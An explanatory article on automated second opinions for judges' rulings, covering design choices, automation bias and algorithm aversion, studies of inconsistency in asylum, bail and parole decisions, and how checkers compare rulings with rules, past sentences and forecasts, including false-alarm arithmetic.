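# Automated Second Opinions on Judges' Decisions and the Risk of Automation Bias

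## What is an automated second opinion on a judge's decision?

An automated second opinion is a computer system's assessment of a decision that a human judge has already reached, at least provisionally. The system, or checker, checks a ruling or draft, sometimes with the case file, and flags anything that looks wrong, such as a prison term well outside the usual range or a citation to a case that does not exist. The judge keeps the power to decide. Some checkers are statistical models built on past cases. Others are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can process case papers and write an answer with reasons. Versions of the idea have been used in disability hearings in the United States and in some courts in China.

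In one modest example, Sir Colin Birss, Chancellor of the High Court of England and Wales, finishes writing a judgment, then gives it to a secure version of Microsoft's Copilot and asks for any internal inconsistencies. He said in a speech, *Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026), that he does not always agree with the results but has clarified wording in drafts because of them. "It's not judging the case, but it is helping me," he told a later audience, according to Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026). He added that clerks and assistants can do a similar job, though the software takes only seconds.

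A risk score, unlike a second opinion, is a statistical estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss court. The judge usually sees it before deciding, when there is no ruling to assess, and a forecast of reoffending cannot show whether a sentence is lawful or consistent with other sentences. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on these tools, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) treat the score as one input to a decision that the judge still makes. Some Chinese criminal courts give judges an estimate of "social harm" drawn from similar past cases. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) likens this estimate to the American scores because judges use it as a reference point for the sentence.

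With a drafting tool, the software produces the first draft and the judge provides the second opinion by checking it. In early 2026, about six civil judges in Los Angeles began using Learned Hand, a platform that summarizes motions and drafts tentative rulings in the judge's own style. KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026) reported that the judges must review and edit every draft before it becomes a tentative ruling.

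A machine could also replace the judge. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, Vos (2026), the head of civil justice in England and Wales, predicted that dedicated programs would decide many routine disputes, at first only where the parties agree. Human judges would keep the final appeals about basic rights. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary there is officially more reserved. Its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, from October 2026, allows for AI that supports judicial decisions but not AI that replaces them.

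### Four design choices

Checkers vary a great deal. Suppose a man pleads guilty to burglary, and the judge settles on 39 months in prison. A checker compares the term with past sentences and finds it long for a burglary of this kind. What happens to the man next depends on what the checker examines, when its finding appears, who sees it and what the rules then require.

The first question is when the judge sees the checker's figure. If the judge sees it before forming any view, the figure is advice, and the judge may never arrive at 39 months. If the judge first records 39 months as a provisional decision, meaning one that the judge enters before seeing the checker's view and can still change, there are two separate opinions to compare. In *Invisible Judgments*, Dominguez Braswell (2026), a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, proposes something similar, in which a system records her tentative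 view after a first pass through the case and shows it to her later. She concedes that a badly built prompt could harden a first instinct instead of testing it. The check can also come after the court has issued the sentence. By then the man is in prison, the judge usually cannot simply change the number, and the finding matters mainly as grounds for an appeal or as a lesson for later cases.

The most ambitious target for a checker is the outcome. An outcome check needs a benchmark to compare the ruling with, which can be a rule, past rulings, a predicted outcome or a model's own answer. In the burglary case, the benchmark is a set of past sentences, and the checker produces a deviation alert, a warning that a ruling differs from those in cases the system treats as similar. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Assault Sentence Prediction in New Zealand* (2022) suggests using a sentence-prediction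 model in roughly this way to verify and improve sentencing.

A check on legal reasoning would look beyond the number to the judge's draft reasons. It might find that they never mention the guilty plea, which reduces the sentence in many legal systems. *AR-BENCH* (2026), a test of how well models detect, classify and correct errors in judgments, includes a category for failure to consider sentencing factors. The example for that category is a Chinese fraud-related case in which the defendant surrendered voluntarily and had no earlier offense.

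The narrowest kind of automated second opinion checks only a decision's citations. Schlegel, in *The Order of Work*, wants courts to run every brief through an automated check that links each citation to the underlying opinion or exhibit, and a court could run the same check on its own rulings. There is some need for this, as *La Presse* reported in March 2026 that a Quebec judge's decision cited fake case law. Lee (2026), in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, attributes this to the judge's use of AI to write it. But a citation check doesn't assess the length of a sentence, so it would pass the 39-month sentence, or one of 390 months, as long as the cited cases were real.

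*Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) describes a further advantage of narrow checks. A tool that checks for one or a few kinds of error can learn from enough examples to cover the typical case, and it can use the same information as the adjudicator. Systems that predict whole outcomes typically lack that information, so the burglary alert may reflect only a fact that the judge heard in court and that is missing from the database.

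The politics of a second opinion depend on who sees it. Birss alone sees what Copilot returns, and the New Zealand paper also favors leaving the tool entirely to judges, to protect judicial independence. But if the burglar's judge reads a private alert and keeps the sentence at 39 months, the burglar will never learn of the alert. If it goes to court managers, it becomes data about the judge. Dominguez Braswell objects to using a judge's first instincts this way, and would give the record the same protection as her notes and drafts. If the alert goes to the parties, the defense could use it to begin an appeal, as could the prosecution if the sentence had looked too short. An appeal court that sees the alert must decide how much weight to give a statistical comparison as evidence of legal error. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* favors informing both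 sides. But litigants in California will not know whether a judge has used the Learned Hand tool on their case, according to Route Fifty's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026).

Finally, the rules may let a judge ignore an alert, or may require the judge to give written reasons or refer the case to another judge. Written reasons for the 39 months may help the burglar and any appeal court, but they also make disagreeing with the alert slightly more work. Some judges will do that work, while others may shorten the sentence until the alert goes away. Referral adds more work. The written rule may also differ from what judges feel bound to do. In the interviews with American judges in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), one judge said that the court had asked judges to go along with a pretrial risk tool's recommendations because it was running a pilot,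 although the tool's backers maintain that no judge has to follow them.

Together, these choices can lead to quite different outcomes for the same sentence. If the system alerts the judge privately after a provisional decision, and the judge has no duty to respond, the burglar's term changes only if the alert persuades the judge. If the system refers every outlier to a second judge after the sentence is issued, the term may be reduced even if the first judge had good reasons for it, and the judge's colleagues learn which sentences get referred.

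### Trusting the machine too much, too little or selectively

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds. A commission error is acting on machine advice that is wrong. For example, the judge might have chosen 39 months because the burglar threatened the woman who found him in her kitchen, but then cut the term because of an alert from a checker whose data have no field for threats. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, the judge might forget to give credit for the guilty plea, but no alert appears because the total still falls inside the normal range. The judge assumes the sentence is fine, and nobody rereads the draft. Omission errors deserve particular attention with second opinions because a checker that flags only unusual rulings will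 produce no alert for most rulings.

The idea grew out of research on cockpits and other settings where people monitor automated processes. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flight task. Half of the students had a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. The experimenters told this group that the computer was very reliable but could be wrong, and that the gauges were always right. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), students with the computer missed 41% of the events that it failed to announce, against 3% for students with only the gauges, and they followed about 65% of its false prompts even though the gauges contradicted them.

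The computer still helped on balance, though it created new errors where it failed. Skitka reports in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on this work, that the aided students responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events overall and the unaided students to about 84. In a follow-up experiment with 144 students, neither a second crew member nor an instruction to verify every prompt affected either kind of error. Explaining the two errors to students beforehand reduced commission errors from an average of 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but did not change omission errors. Students at a flight simulator differ greatly from judges, and they had a row of gauges showing the right answer, which a sentencing judge lacks.

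Researchers have since applied the concept to AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes automation bias as a tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort or when they already thought well of AI. A judge with a full list of hearings is in a similar position to the people for whom corrections took extra effort. The report adds that the size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, so a percentage measured in one setting may not apply in another.

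Anchoring occurs when the first figure or answer a person sees influences their later judgment. It can look like automation bias, but it can happen without a machine. A judge who reads a suggested award of $50,000 before turning to the medical evidence may finish near $50,000 without deciding to trust the software. Dominguez Braswell points to a study of 167 federal magistrate judges that found anchoring influenced their decisions, and to later work in which irrelevant numbers skewed damages and sentences. A judge's own number can also act as an anchor. The judge in the burglary case, who has already written down 39 months, may read the checker's objection mainly to find an answer to it.

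Some judges will err the other way through algorithm aversion, which means giving machine advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. For example, a judge who once caught the checker in a silly mistake might dismiss its later, correct warning that a sentence exceeds the legal maximum. The nearest evidence from real courts concerns risk scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find high rates of override, meaning human decisions that depart from the machine's recommendation, and at most modest effects of the scores on pretrial and sentencing decisions. But an override does not prove aversion. The judge may have noticed something real that the tool could not record, such as remorse, or may have reacted to an irrelevant cue, such as the defendant's demeanor, and counting overrides does not distinguish between these cases.

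A judge can also show selective adherence, which means following machine advice when it fits the judge's own prior belief or stereotype and ignoring it otherwise. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a 2022 article on public-sector decisions in which Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc discuss selective adherence alongside automation bias. For example, a judge who believes that young men from one neighborhood are dangerous might accept alerts that their sentences are too short and dismiss alerts that their sentences are too long. This judge might follow half of all alerts and so appear to be exercising independent judgment, even though every change lengthens the sentences of these young men.

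### The central difficulty

How much a checker improves decisions depends on whether judges accept its correct alerts and reject its wrong ones. Suppose a checker issues 100 alerts, of which 60 are right and 40 are wrong, and that accepting a right alert corrects one ruling while accepting a wrong alert spoils one. A judge who accepts every alert corrects 60 rulings and spoils 40, for a net gain of 20. A judge who rejects every alert gains nothing. A judge who accepts 45 of the right alerts and 10 of the wrong ones has a net gain of 35, despite accepting far fewer alerts than the first judge. If only 40 of the alerts were right, accepting all of them would do net harm. These figures leave out any further harm from judges taking less care over rulings the checker doesn't flag.

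It is hard to design a system that helps people tell right advice from wrong. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) describes experiments that gave people a second opinion alongside an AI model's advice, in the hope of reducing over-reliance without increasing under-reliance. Second opinions, especially those that disagreed with the model, seem to have helped less than they could have because people also saw them when the model was right. Showing them only when the model is wrong would require knowing in advance when it is wrong, which would make a second opinion unnecessary. Participants did rely on the model more when it was correct than when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell the difference, but this doesn't establish whether judges can do the same in real cases.

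Courts also face the problem that the right decision is often unclear even afterward. Laux and Ruschemeier observe that automation bias is hard to prove because the unbiased, true outcome of many decisions will be difficult or even impossible to identify. In the burglary case, there is no independent measure of the correct sentence. A judge who cuts the sentence after the alert could be correcting a mistake or making a commission error, while holding at 39 months could reflect sound judgment or algorithm aversion, and the court record may not show which.

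## Why do people propose one?

Researchers can detect error by comparing thousands of judges' decisions, even if nobody can know the right sentence for a particular burglar. If two judges hear the same mix of cases, and one grants almost every request while the other refuses almost every one, at least one of them must often be wrong. Most proposals for automated second opinions start from findings like this, so it matters whether the judges heard the same mix of cases.

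### Asylum and the luck of the draw

Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, analyzed 140,000 asylum decisions by 225 American immigration judges. Colombians who sought asylum in Miami had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building. If these two judges saw the same mix of claims, they would have disagreed about at least 83 claims in every 100. If each claim also had one right answer, one judge or the other would have been wrong in each disagreement, so their error rates would add up to at least 83%. The figures cannot show how many of those errors each judge made.

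That calculation depends on random assignment. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, from a nonpartisan organization that analyzes government records, explains that immigration courts assign incoming applications to their judges at random. A judge with enough cases should therefore get about the same share of strong and weak claims as other judges in the same court, just as the two groups in a drug trial get similar patients. TRAC found that the typical asylum seeker faced a gap of more than 56 percentage points between the harshest and most generous judges in the court. But judges can agree, since the gap was under 10 points in 12 of the 48 courts.

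In 2008 the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, controlled statistically for differences between cases. In 14 of 19 courts, people who had applied for asylum on their own initiative were still at least four times as likely to win before the court's most generous judge as before its harshest. This is weaker evidence than random assignment would give, because the records do not show how strong each claim was.

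The gaps between judges persist. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) reported that one San Francisco judge granted 97.1% of asylum claims and another granted 4.8%. Timing may explain a little of this difference, because the figures cover six years in which grant rates fell steeply across the country. A judge who heard mostly recent cases would look harsher than one who heard mostly older ones.

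Since then the judges' decisions have become more alike, but not necessarily more accurate. According to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), 279 immigration judges were fired or resigned over two fiscal years, and the government hired many new ones. Of the 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout 2021–2026, three-quarters now refuse a larger share of claims than they did at the start. When judges refuse 94% of all claims, they have little room to differ, and they could all be making the same mistake.

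### Bail in New York

Bail offers a firmer test because the judge has to predict something that will either happen or not. In New York City, the judge predicts whether a defendant will return to court if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a model on past cases to estimate this risk, then simulated letting the model choose whom to jail. In the simulation, crime (here mostly failing to appear in court) fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail. Alternatively, the number of people in jail fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

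Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues partly got around this problem by using the near-random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom are more lenient than others. The defendants whom lenient judges released give some idea of how similar defendants jailed by strict judges would have behaved.

This comparison also suggests what the judges were getting wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi recount that the additional people jailed by stricter judges came from across the whole range of risk, whereas strict judges who ranked defendants well would have added only the next most risky. Judges seemed to give too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge, and to treat low-risk people as dangerous if the charge was serious. Even a model trained to imitate the judges did better than they did,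 which suggests that inconsistency was a large part of the problem.

A judge could reply that other things matter besides whether a defendant misses court. The judge may be lenient toward the young, or may have noticed something in the courtroom that the records leave out. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) developed a statistical test that allows for much of this. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) applied the approach to the 25 judges who heard the most cases in the same New York data, which run from 2008 to 2013.

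The test identifies choices that no accurate forecaster would make. Suppose a judge releases some defendants from the riskiest tenth, and 40% of them miss court. The same judge jails some defendants from the safest tenth, and at most 25% of them would have missed court, based on how similar defendants behaved when lenient judges released them. If the two groups are alike in the characteristics that the judge may legitimately care about, such as age, the judge could have done better by jailing the first group and releasing the second. This holds however strict the judge is and whatever the judge noticed in the courtroom, because good private information should have led the judge to jail the riskier group.

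At least 20% of the 25 judges, or five, failed this test. The share depends on which characteristics may affect a judge's preferences, and it rises to 32% if these are race and whether the charge is a felony. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted new arrests as well as missed court dates, at least 64% failed. The judges who failed did not distinguish enough between low-risk and high-risk defendants. The largest errors all concerned the safest and riskiest fifths of defendants, and the judges' choices about everyone in between passed the test.

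The result still depends on an assumption about what judges care about. The data do not record family circumstances, so a judge who releases single parents for their children's sake would look like a poor forecaster if single parents also miss court more often. New York also changed its bail law in 2019, so the same judges might do better or worse today.

These findings support a second opinion more than they support letting a machine decide. Replacing the judges who failed the test with a statistical rule did at least as well as leaving them in place, under a range of views about how to weigh jail against missed court dates. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the benefit becomes ambiguous if the rule replaces every judge. They also describe a study which found that the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial score, misclassified more defendants than judges did on their own. A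 checker for bail might therefore do the most good if it gave opinions only on very safe and very risky defendants, provided its model was as good as the one in the New York study. Even then, the simulated gains assume that judges would follow it.

### The hungry judges

A more famous study, published in 2011 by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso, analyzed 1,112 parole decisions that eight judges in Israel made over 50 days. The chance of a favorable decision was about 65% just after a break and fell almost to zero before the next one. The researchers attributed the pattern to fatigue. *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) shows how often writers on AI and law answer worries about biased algorithms by citing this result and arguing that machines, even if biased, do not get tired or hungry.

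Critics doubt that hunger explains much of the effect. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed court staff and found that the order of cases was not random. The judges usually tried to finish one prison's cases before a break, and they tended to leave prisoners without lawyers, who generally do worse, until the end of a session. A lawyer with several clients could also choose their order, and may have started with the strongest case. Danziger and colleagues replied that the effect remained after they controlled for legal representation, but they did not report whether it had shrunk.

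The psychologist Andreas Glöckner showed that the pattern could arise even if hunger had no effect. Favorable decisions took longer, perhaps because they needed more justification. Glöckner simulated a judge who never tires, hears cases in random order and stops when the next case looks too long for the session. Long cases, most of which are favorable, then drop out near the end, so the success rate falls sharply before each break. Another psychologist, Daniel Lakens, thinks the original effect is too large to be true. He argues that if hunger impaired people this badly, it would noticeably disrupt society every day just before lunch.

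The asylum and bail studies make a stronger case for machines than the parole study does, mainly because their cases were assigned at random, or nearly so, and the parole cases were not. A checker built on the parole result might warn judges about refusals late in the morning, even though many of those cases were heard late because the prisoner had no lawyer. If hunger were the cause, the court could move the breaks instead of using a checker.

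Better evidence of human error also would not settle whether courts should use automated second opinions. In *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, Peluso Lopes (2025) objects to the common argument that objective machines should replace biased judges, because machines make errors of their own that are harder to detect and can spread further. A biased checker could affect everyone in a court system that uses it, not just the people who come before one judge.

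### Warnings about bias

Several researchers want to use patterns in judges' decisions to warn the judges. The economist Daniel Chen has looked for such patterns in millions of American rulings. His paper *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* (2018) reports that asylum judges are one to two percentage points less likely to grant a claim if they granted the previous one, as though they felt a refusal was due. They are also 3.7 percentage points more likely to grant asylum the day after a football win than the day after a loss. Federal judges seem to round down the days in a sentence, but not the months, on the defendant's birthday.

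Chen's version of a second opinion, which he calls judicial analytics, would be triggered when a model can predict a ruling from something irrelevant, such as football results, or before anyone has presented the facts. Either may indicate a problem with the decision. *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions*, which Chen co-wrote with Dunn, Sagun and others, treats early predictability as a concern in its own right. The system would tell judges which irrelevant factors appear to sway them, to prevent snap judgments and indifference. Chen reasons that these factors have most influence when a judge doesn't much mind which way a case goes. He only outlines how the warnings would work, and has suggested using the data to teach judges in general terms.

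General teaching may be the right use of these patterns, because they are very weak evidence about any single ruling. If a football win raises the grant rate by 3.7 points, roughly four in every 100 rulings would have gone the other way after a loss. A warning on all 100 would be irrelevant to 96 of them, and the judge could not tell which four it applied to. Early predictability is also ambiguous, since a judge may be predictable because of prejudice or because the last 50 applicants all fled the same well-documented persecution.

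There are also human remedies for the same problem. In Chen's data, the football effect almost disappears when the asylum seeker has a lawyer. Training may help as well. After TRAC published its first report on asylum disparities in 2006, the Justice Department introduced more training, mentoring and supervision for immigration judges. The gaps between judges narrowed for a few years and then widened again, by an average of 27% across 16 courts. TRAC cannot show that training caused the improvement, but if it did, the effect wore off, whereas an automated checker would continue to run on every case.

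Gong (2024), in *Reducing Judicial Bias by Using Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a more intrusive system with three parts:

- One model studies a judge's past verdicts and writes a private report on possible biases, for example harsher sentences for foreign defendants whose cases were otherwise similar.
- Another watches for new cases that involve a party with the same characteristics. During the trial, it privately reminds the judge not to let them influence the decision.
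- A final model examines the judge's provisional decision. If it calculates a high enough probability of bias, it sends the judge its analysis, a set of similar cases and a recommended decision.

The judge still decides, but if a judge departs from similar cases too often and does not amend the rulings after an alert, the system may report this to a higher authority. A judge who expects a report has a reason to amend a sound but unusual ruling, because the easiest way to avoid trouble is to rule as other judges do. This is safe only if the other judges are right. In the immigration courts of June 2026, a system that compared each decision with recent ones would have flagged the few grants of asylum and passed almost every refusal.

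Court managers can do something similar without a machine. The GAO reported that by 2008 the agency that runs the immigration courts was already using information on judges with unusually high or low grant rates. A supervisor who sees such a figure can at least ask the judge about it. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues recommended better training and stronger, more independent appeals. They decided against enforced quotas for asylum decisions, and Gong's reporting rule could become roughly that in practice. An appeal court gives reasons that the judge and both parties can read, but somebody has to bring the appeal, and a person without a lawyer may not know how.

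### Help with sentencing

Donohue (2019), in *A Replacement for Justitia's Scales*, proposes a gentler tool for sentencing. Software would read transcripts and court documents to build a database of past sentences and the reasons for them, so that a judge could look up sentences for, say, young men who robbed a shop with a knife and hurt nobody. Earlier databases like this struggled partly because judges and their staff had to enter the data themselves. Donohue would then add an assistant that alerts judges when they depart from their own past practice, when a case has an unusual feature, or when they regularly differ from colleagues. The assistant is meant to counter unconscious bias and tiredness. Donohue thinks it would be most useful in state trial courts, where many judges have no clerk to talk to.

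Past practice is a doubtful guide, however. If a judge has always been too hard on burglars, an alert about departing from that habit will discourage a lenient sentence even when it is right. Donohue worries that risk scores act as an anchor, pulling judges toward the single aim of keeping dangerous people locked up. A figure from the judge's own past could similarly anchor the judge to habit. Donohue also concedes that a badly designed assistant could amount to improper interference in the case, because it would influence the judge outside the hearing.

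The United States has already tried to make criminal sentences more consistent, using rules instead of software. In 1984, Congress created a commission to write sentencing guidelines, and required that the top of each range be no more than 25% above the bottom. An early draft had judges calculate the fourth root of the property damage. The final version was simpler, but many judges resented it because it kept them from properly considering each defendant. In 2005, the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory. Donohue cites some evidence that differences between judges grew afterward, and by 2018 about half of federal sentences fell outside the recommended range.

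A checker for sentencing presents the same choice. Requiring judges to follow it will make sentences more alike but override good reasons for departing from the norm, while making it optional will leave many of the differences in place. Everyone can read guidelines in advance, so a defense lawyer can argue that the range is wrong for this client. A private assistant allows no such argument, but it could draw attention to a detail of the case that the commission never thought of.

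### Raising doubts instead of giving answers

Some designs avoid recommending a decision. Hilary Evans Cameron, Avi Goldfarb and Leah Morris propose using AI to reduce wrongful refusals of refugee claims by making decision-makers less certain when they are likely to refuse. For example, an official might disbelieve a woman because she gave two different dates for her arrest, and the system could point out that truthful people often misremember dates. The system would raise doubts only about refusals, because a wrongful refusal can send someone back to persecution or death.

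A system that questions only refusals will also lead officials to reverse some correct ones. Suppose officials refuse 60 of 100 claims, and 15 of those refusals are wrong. If the system persuades them to reverse ten wrong refusals and five correct ones, wrongful refusals fall from 15 to five, but five more people receive asylum they are not entitled to. Anyone who thinks a wrongful refusal is much worse than a wrongful grant will accept that exchange. A government that wants fewer refugees may not, and it could build a similar system that questions only grants. One-sided alerts can also be unfair if the system raises them more often for some groups of applicants than for others.

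The law can favor one kind of error over another without any software. A rule that gives refugees the benefit of the doubt does this openly, and a court can enforce it on appeal. But the rule helps only if the official feels some doubt. An official who is confident that a claimant is lying will refuse the claim with a clear conscience. The AI is supposed to make that official less confident.

Federico Cabitza and colleagues have worked on "frictional" designs, which deliberately make a machine's advice harder to accept without thought. In one form, the system presents arguments for both sides instead of an answer, even when nothing looks wrong. In the burglary case, it might give the best arguments for a shorter sentence and for a longer one, then leave the judge to choose. This is meant to prevent automation bias by giving the judge no single recommendation to follow.

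Courts already have people who argue both sides. If both lawyers are competent, the system may add little except reading time, and it can make a one-sided case look balanced by producing a respectable argument for a hopeless position. It has more to offer when one party has no lawyer, as often happens in asylum cases, but it would still be a poor substitute for one. A machine that argues for people does not let them present their own side of the case, and Peluso Lopes draws on research showing that people judge a procedure partly by whether they could do so, even when it was unlikely to change the result.

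LLMs make it possible to question a judge's reasoning while it is still taking shape. Dominguez Braswell's idea of storing a judge's first instinct is part of a larger plan for systems that interrupt the judge at a few important moments. Before offering help, the system would prompt the judge to frame the issue, then show that framing beside the parties' versions. If the judge's wording follows one side's brief almost exactly, the judge may have adopted that side's view without noticing. The system would also flag facts the judge seems to be assuming and prompt the judge to check whether the record supports them. It could search earlier rulings for signs that the judge leans too often in one direction.

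She sees several risks in this. Questions about gaps in the case could lead a judge to consider matters that neither party raised, so she would restrict the system to material such as the parties' submissions. She would also have it ask questions instead of stating conclusions, but a question can imply a conclusion. "Does the record show that the witness had no reason to lie?" suggests that the witness may have lied, and the parties will not be there to respond. She also wants each interruption to take only seconds, which is hard to reconcile with making the judge think again.

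A good clerk or colleague can ask the same questions. *Statistical Precedent* (2020) describes a more generous past in which, at least by legend, federal appeals courts gave almost every case to three judges who read the briefs, heard argument, deliberated at length and wrote several drafts. Colleagues have the advantage that they can disagree in public, but panels have their own irregularities. Chen found that the chance of a dissent rises by five to six percentage points in the quarter before a presidential election, compared with an average dissent rate of 8%. Panels are also expensive because they need three judges where a trial court uses one. A trial judge who sits alone, perhaps without a clerk, has nobody to ask before signing the order, so a machine that asks questions would add more there than on an appeals court.

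## How does the system decide that a ruling looks wrong?

A checker can detect mistakes only indirectly, by comparing a ruling with a benchmark and reporting any mismatch. Which rulings it flags therefore depends on the benchmark its designers chose. The burglar's 39-month sentence could comply with every written rule and match the term an LLM would have chosen, yet exceed the usual sentence for similar burglaries and look too long for someone unlikely to reoffend.

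### Written rules

The simplest checkers compare a ruling with written rules. The software extracts the relevant details from the draft and the recorded facts, such as the offense, the plea and any earlier convictions. It then tests each detail against a rule, for example whether the sentence exceeds the legal maximum. It either passes the draft or reports a specific defect, which the judge can confirm by checking the statute. Insight, software that checks draft disability decisions at the US Social Security Administration, includes many such tests.

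In the *AR-BENCH* case of the defendant who surrendered voluntarily, the original judgment cites five articles of Chinese law. The flawed version omits Article 67, which covers voluntary surrender. A checker can find the omission with just a rule linking surrender to Article 67.

Rule checks fail when the software misreads the papers or when a rule has an exception the designers left out. They also cover only what a rule can specify. If the law calls for a "proportionate" sentence, software can confirm that the draft uses the word, but the law gives no number to compare with a 39-month sentence. A judge who believed the wrong witness can write a decision that passes every check.

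### Past rulings

Past rulings can supply the missing number. Designers fit a statistical model to thousands of earlier sentences, which gives each feature of a case a weight. For the burglary, the model might start at 20 months, add eight for an earlier conviction and subtract four for the guilty plea, giving a predicted sentence of 24 months. The designers also calculate the usual spread, meaning how far actual sentences typically fall from the model's predictions. If the spread is six months, the checker can work out a deviation score:

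deviation score = (sentence − predicted sentence) ÷ usual spread = (39 − 24) ÷ 6 = 2.5

If the alert threshold is 2, a higher score triggers an alert, perhaps with a list of similar cases. A sentence of 35 months would score about 1.8 and would not trigger one. Some Chinese courts have used alerts based on comparisons with similar cases.

Much of the research concerns how to predict the sentence. *Adaptive Sentencing Prediction with Guaranteed Accuracy and Legal Interpretability* (2025) describes a model for Chinese cases of intentional bodily injury. It follows the steps that courts use to set a sentence, and adjusts its weights as new rulings arrive because sentencing practice changes. *Judicial Sentencing Prediction Based on Hybrid Models and Two-Stage Learning Algorithms* (2025) adds a neural network, a flexible model that can pick up influences missing from the official sentencing guidelines.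 This should bring predictions closer to what judges do. But some of those influences may be ones judges should ignore, such as the defendant's home province, and the benchmark would then include them.

This benchmark typically fails by treating an unusual ruling as a wrong one. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) describes a model of court cases that can search for anomalies. In one domestic abuse case, the model gave a 99.5% probability that the court would immediately order the defendant to stay away from the protected person, but the record showed no order. This can happen if the victim's details are missing from the police report or don't reach the court in time. In another case, the model gave a 97% probability of an order, but the court made none because nobody had brought the defendant to the hearing. Both cases may deserve attention, but neither alert shows that a judge made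 a mistake.

A fixed threshold will also produce alerts no matter how good the judges are. If the spread is a standard deviation and sentences follow a bell curve around the predictions, about 5% will fall more than two spreads away, even if every sentence is right. If most judges forget the reduction for guilty pleas, a judge who applies it correctly may trigger an alert for leniency.

The score also becomes less sensitive as judges disagree more, even though inconsistency between judges is one of the main reasons for wanting a checker. If a court's burglary sentences had a spread of ten months instead of six, the same 39-month sentence would score only 1.5 and would not trigger an alert.

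### False alarms and missed errors

Even a fairly good checker can be wrong about most of the rulings it flags. If a court issues 10,000 rulings and 5%, or 500, are wrong, a checker that catches 80% of the wrong rulings and also flags 10% of the sound ones will produce 400 correct flags and 950 false alarms. Only about 30% of the 1,350 flags would be correct, and another 100 wrong rulings would go unflagged. False alarms outnumber correct flags because there are 19 sound rulings for every wrong one.

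A judge who issues 200 rulings a year would receive 27 flags, of which about eight would be correct. Accepting every flag would therefore introduce more errors than it corrected.

The checker classifies 8,950 of the 10,000 rulings correctly, so its overall accuracy is 89.5%. A checker that never flagged anything would score higher, at 95%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make the same point about risk scores. If fewer than 5% of people reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time.

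The value of a flag also depends on how often the court's rulings are wrong. If 20% of them were wrong, the same checker would produce 1,600 correct flags and 800 false alarms, so two-thirds of its flags would be correct. A checker that works well in a court with many errors could therefore be a nuisance in a court with few.

Designers can raise or lower the threshold. The table below compares three settings on the original 10,000 rulings, using invented catch rates for the high and low thresholds.

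| Threshold | Wrong rulings caught | Sound rulings flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 250 (50%) | 190 (2%) | 57% | 250 |
| Middle | 400 (80%) | 950 (10%) | 30% | 100 |
| Low | 450 (90%) | 2,375 (25%) | 16% | 50 |

Moving from the middle setting to the low one catches 50 more errors but adds 1,425 false alarms, more than 28 for each extra error caught. A court that reviews asylum refusals might accept that, while one that reviews parking fines probably would not. Statistics alone cannot determine which setting is right. To reduce missed errors and false alarms at the same time, the designers would need a better model or better information about each case.

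### Predicted outcomes

Some decisions depend on a forecast, and the system can check them against its own. For bail, a model fitted to past cases uses court records about the defendant, such as age, charge and earlier missed court dates, to estimate the probability that the defendant will miss court if released before trial. If the designers define low risk as anything under 10%, and the judge has jailed a burglary defendant whose estimated risk is 8%, the system issues an alert that the judge has detained a low-risk defendant.

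These forecasts are only moderately good. Researchers often measure them by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who goes on to miss court or reoffend than to a randomly chosen person who does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools that found values from 0.64 to 0.73, so these tools put roughly three in ten such pairs in the wrong order. AUC measures only the ranking, so the burglar's 8% could be far too low even if the model ranks him correctly. Very few studies check whether people with a predicted risk of 10% reoffend about 10% of the time.

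Checking a forecast is difficult because outcomes are visible only for the people judges release. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. For example, a judge might see 100 defendants who look identical on paper and release 60, of whom 12, or 20%, miss court. The judge jails the other 40, perhaps because they said something alarming at the hearing. If half of those 40 would have missed court, the true rate for the whole group is 32%, but a model trained on the 60 released defendants would estimate 20% for everyone. A checker built on that model would understate the risk of the 40 people in jail and could flag sound decisions to jail them as mistakes.

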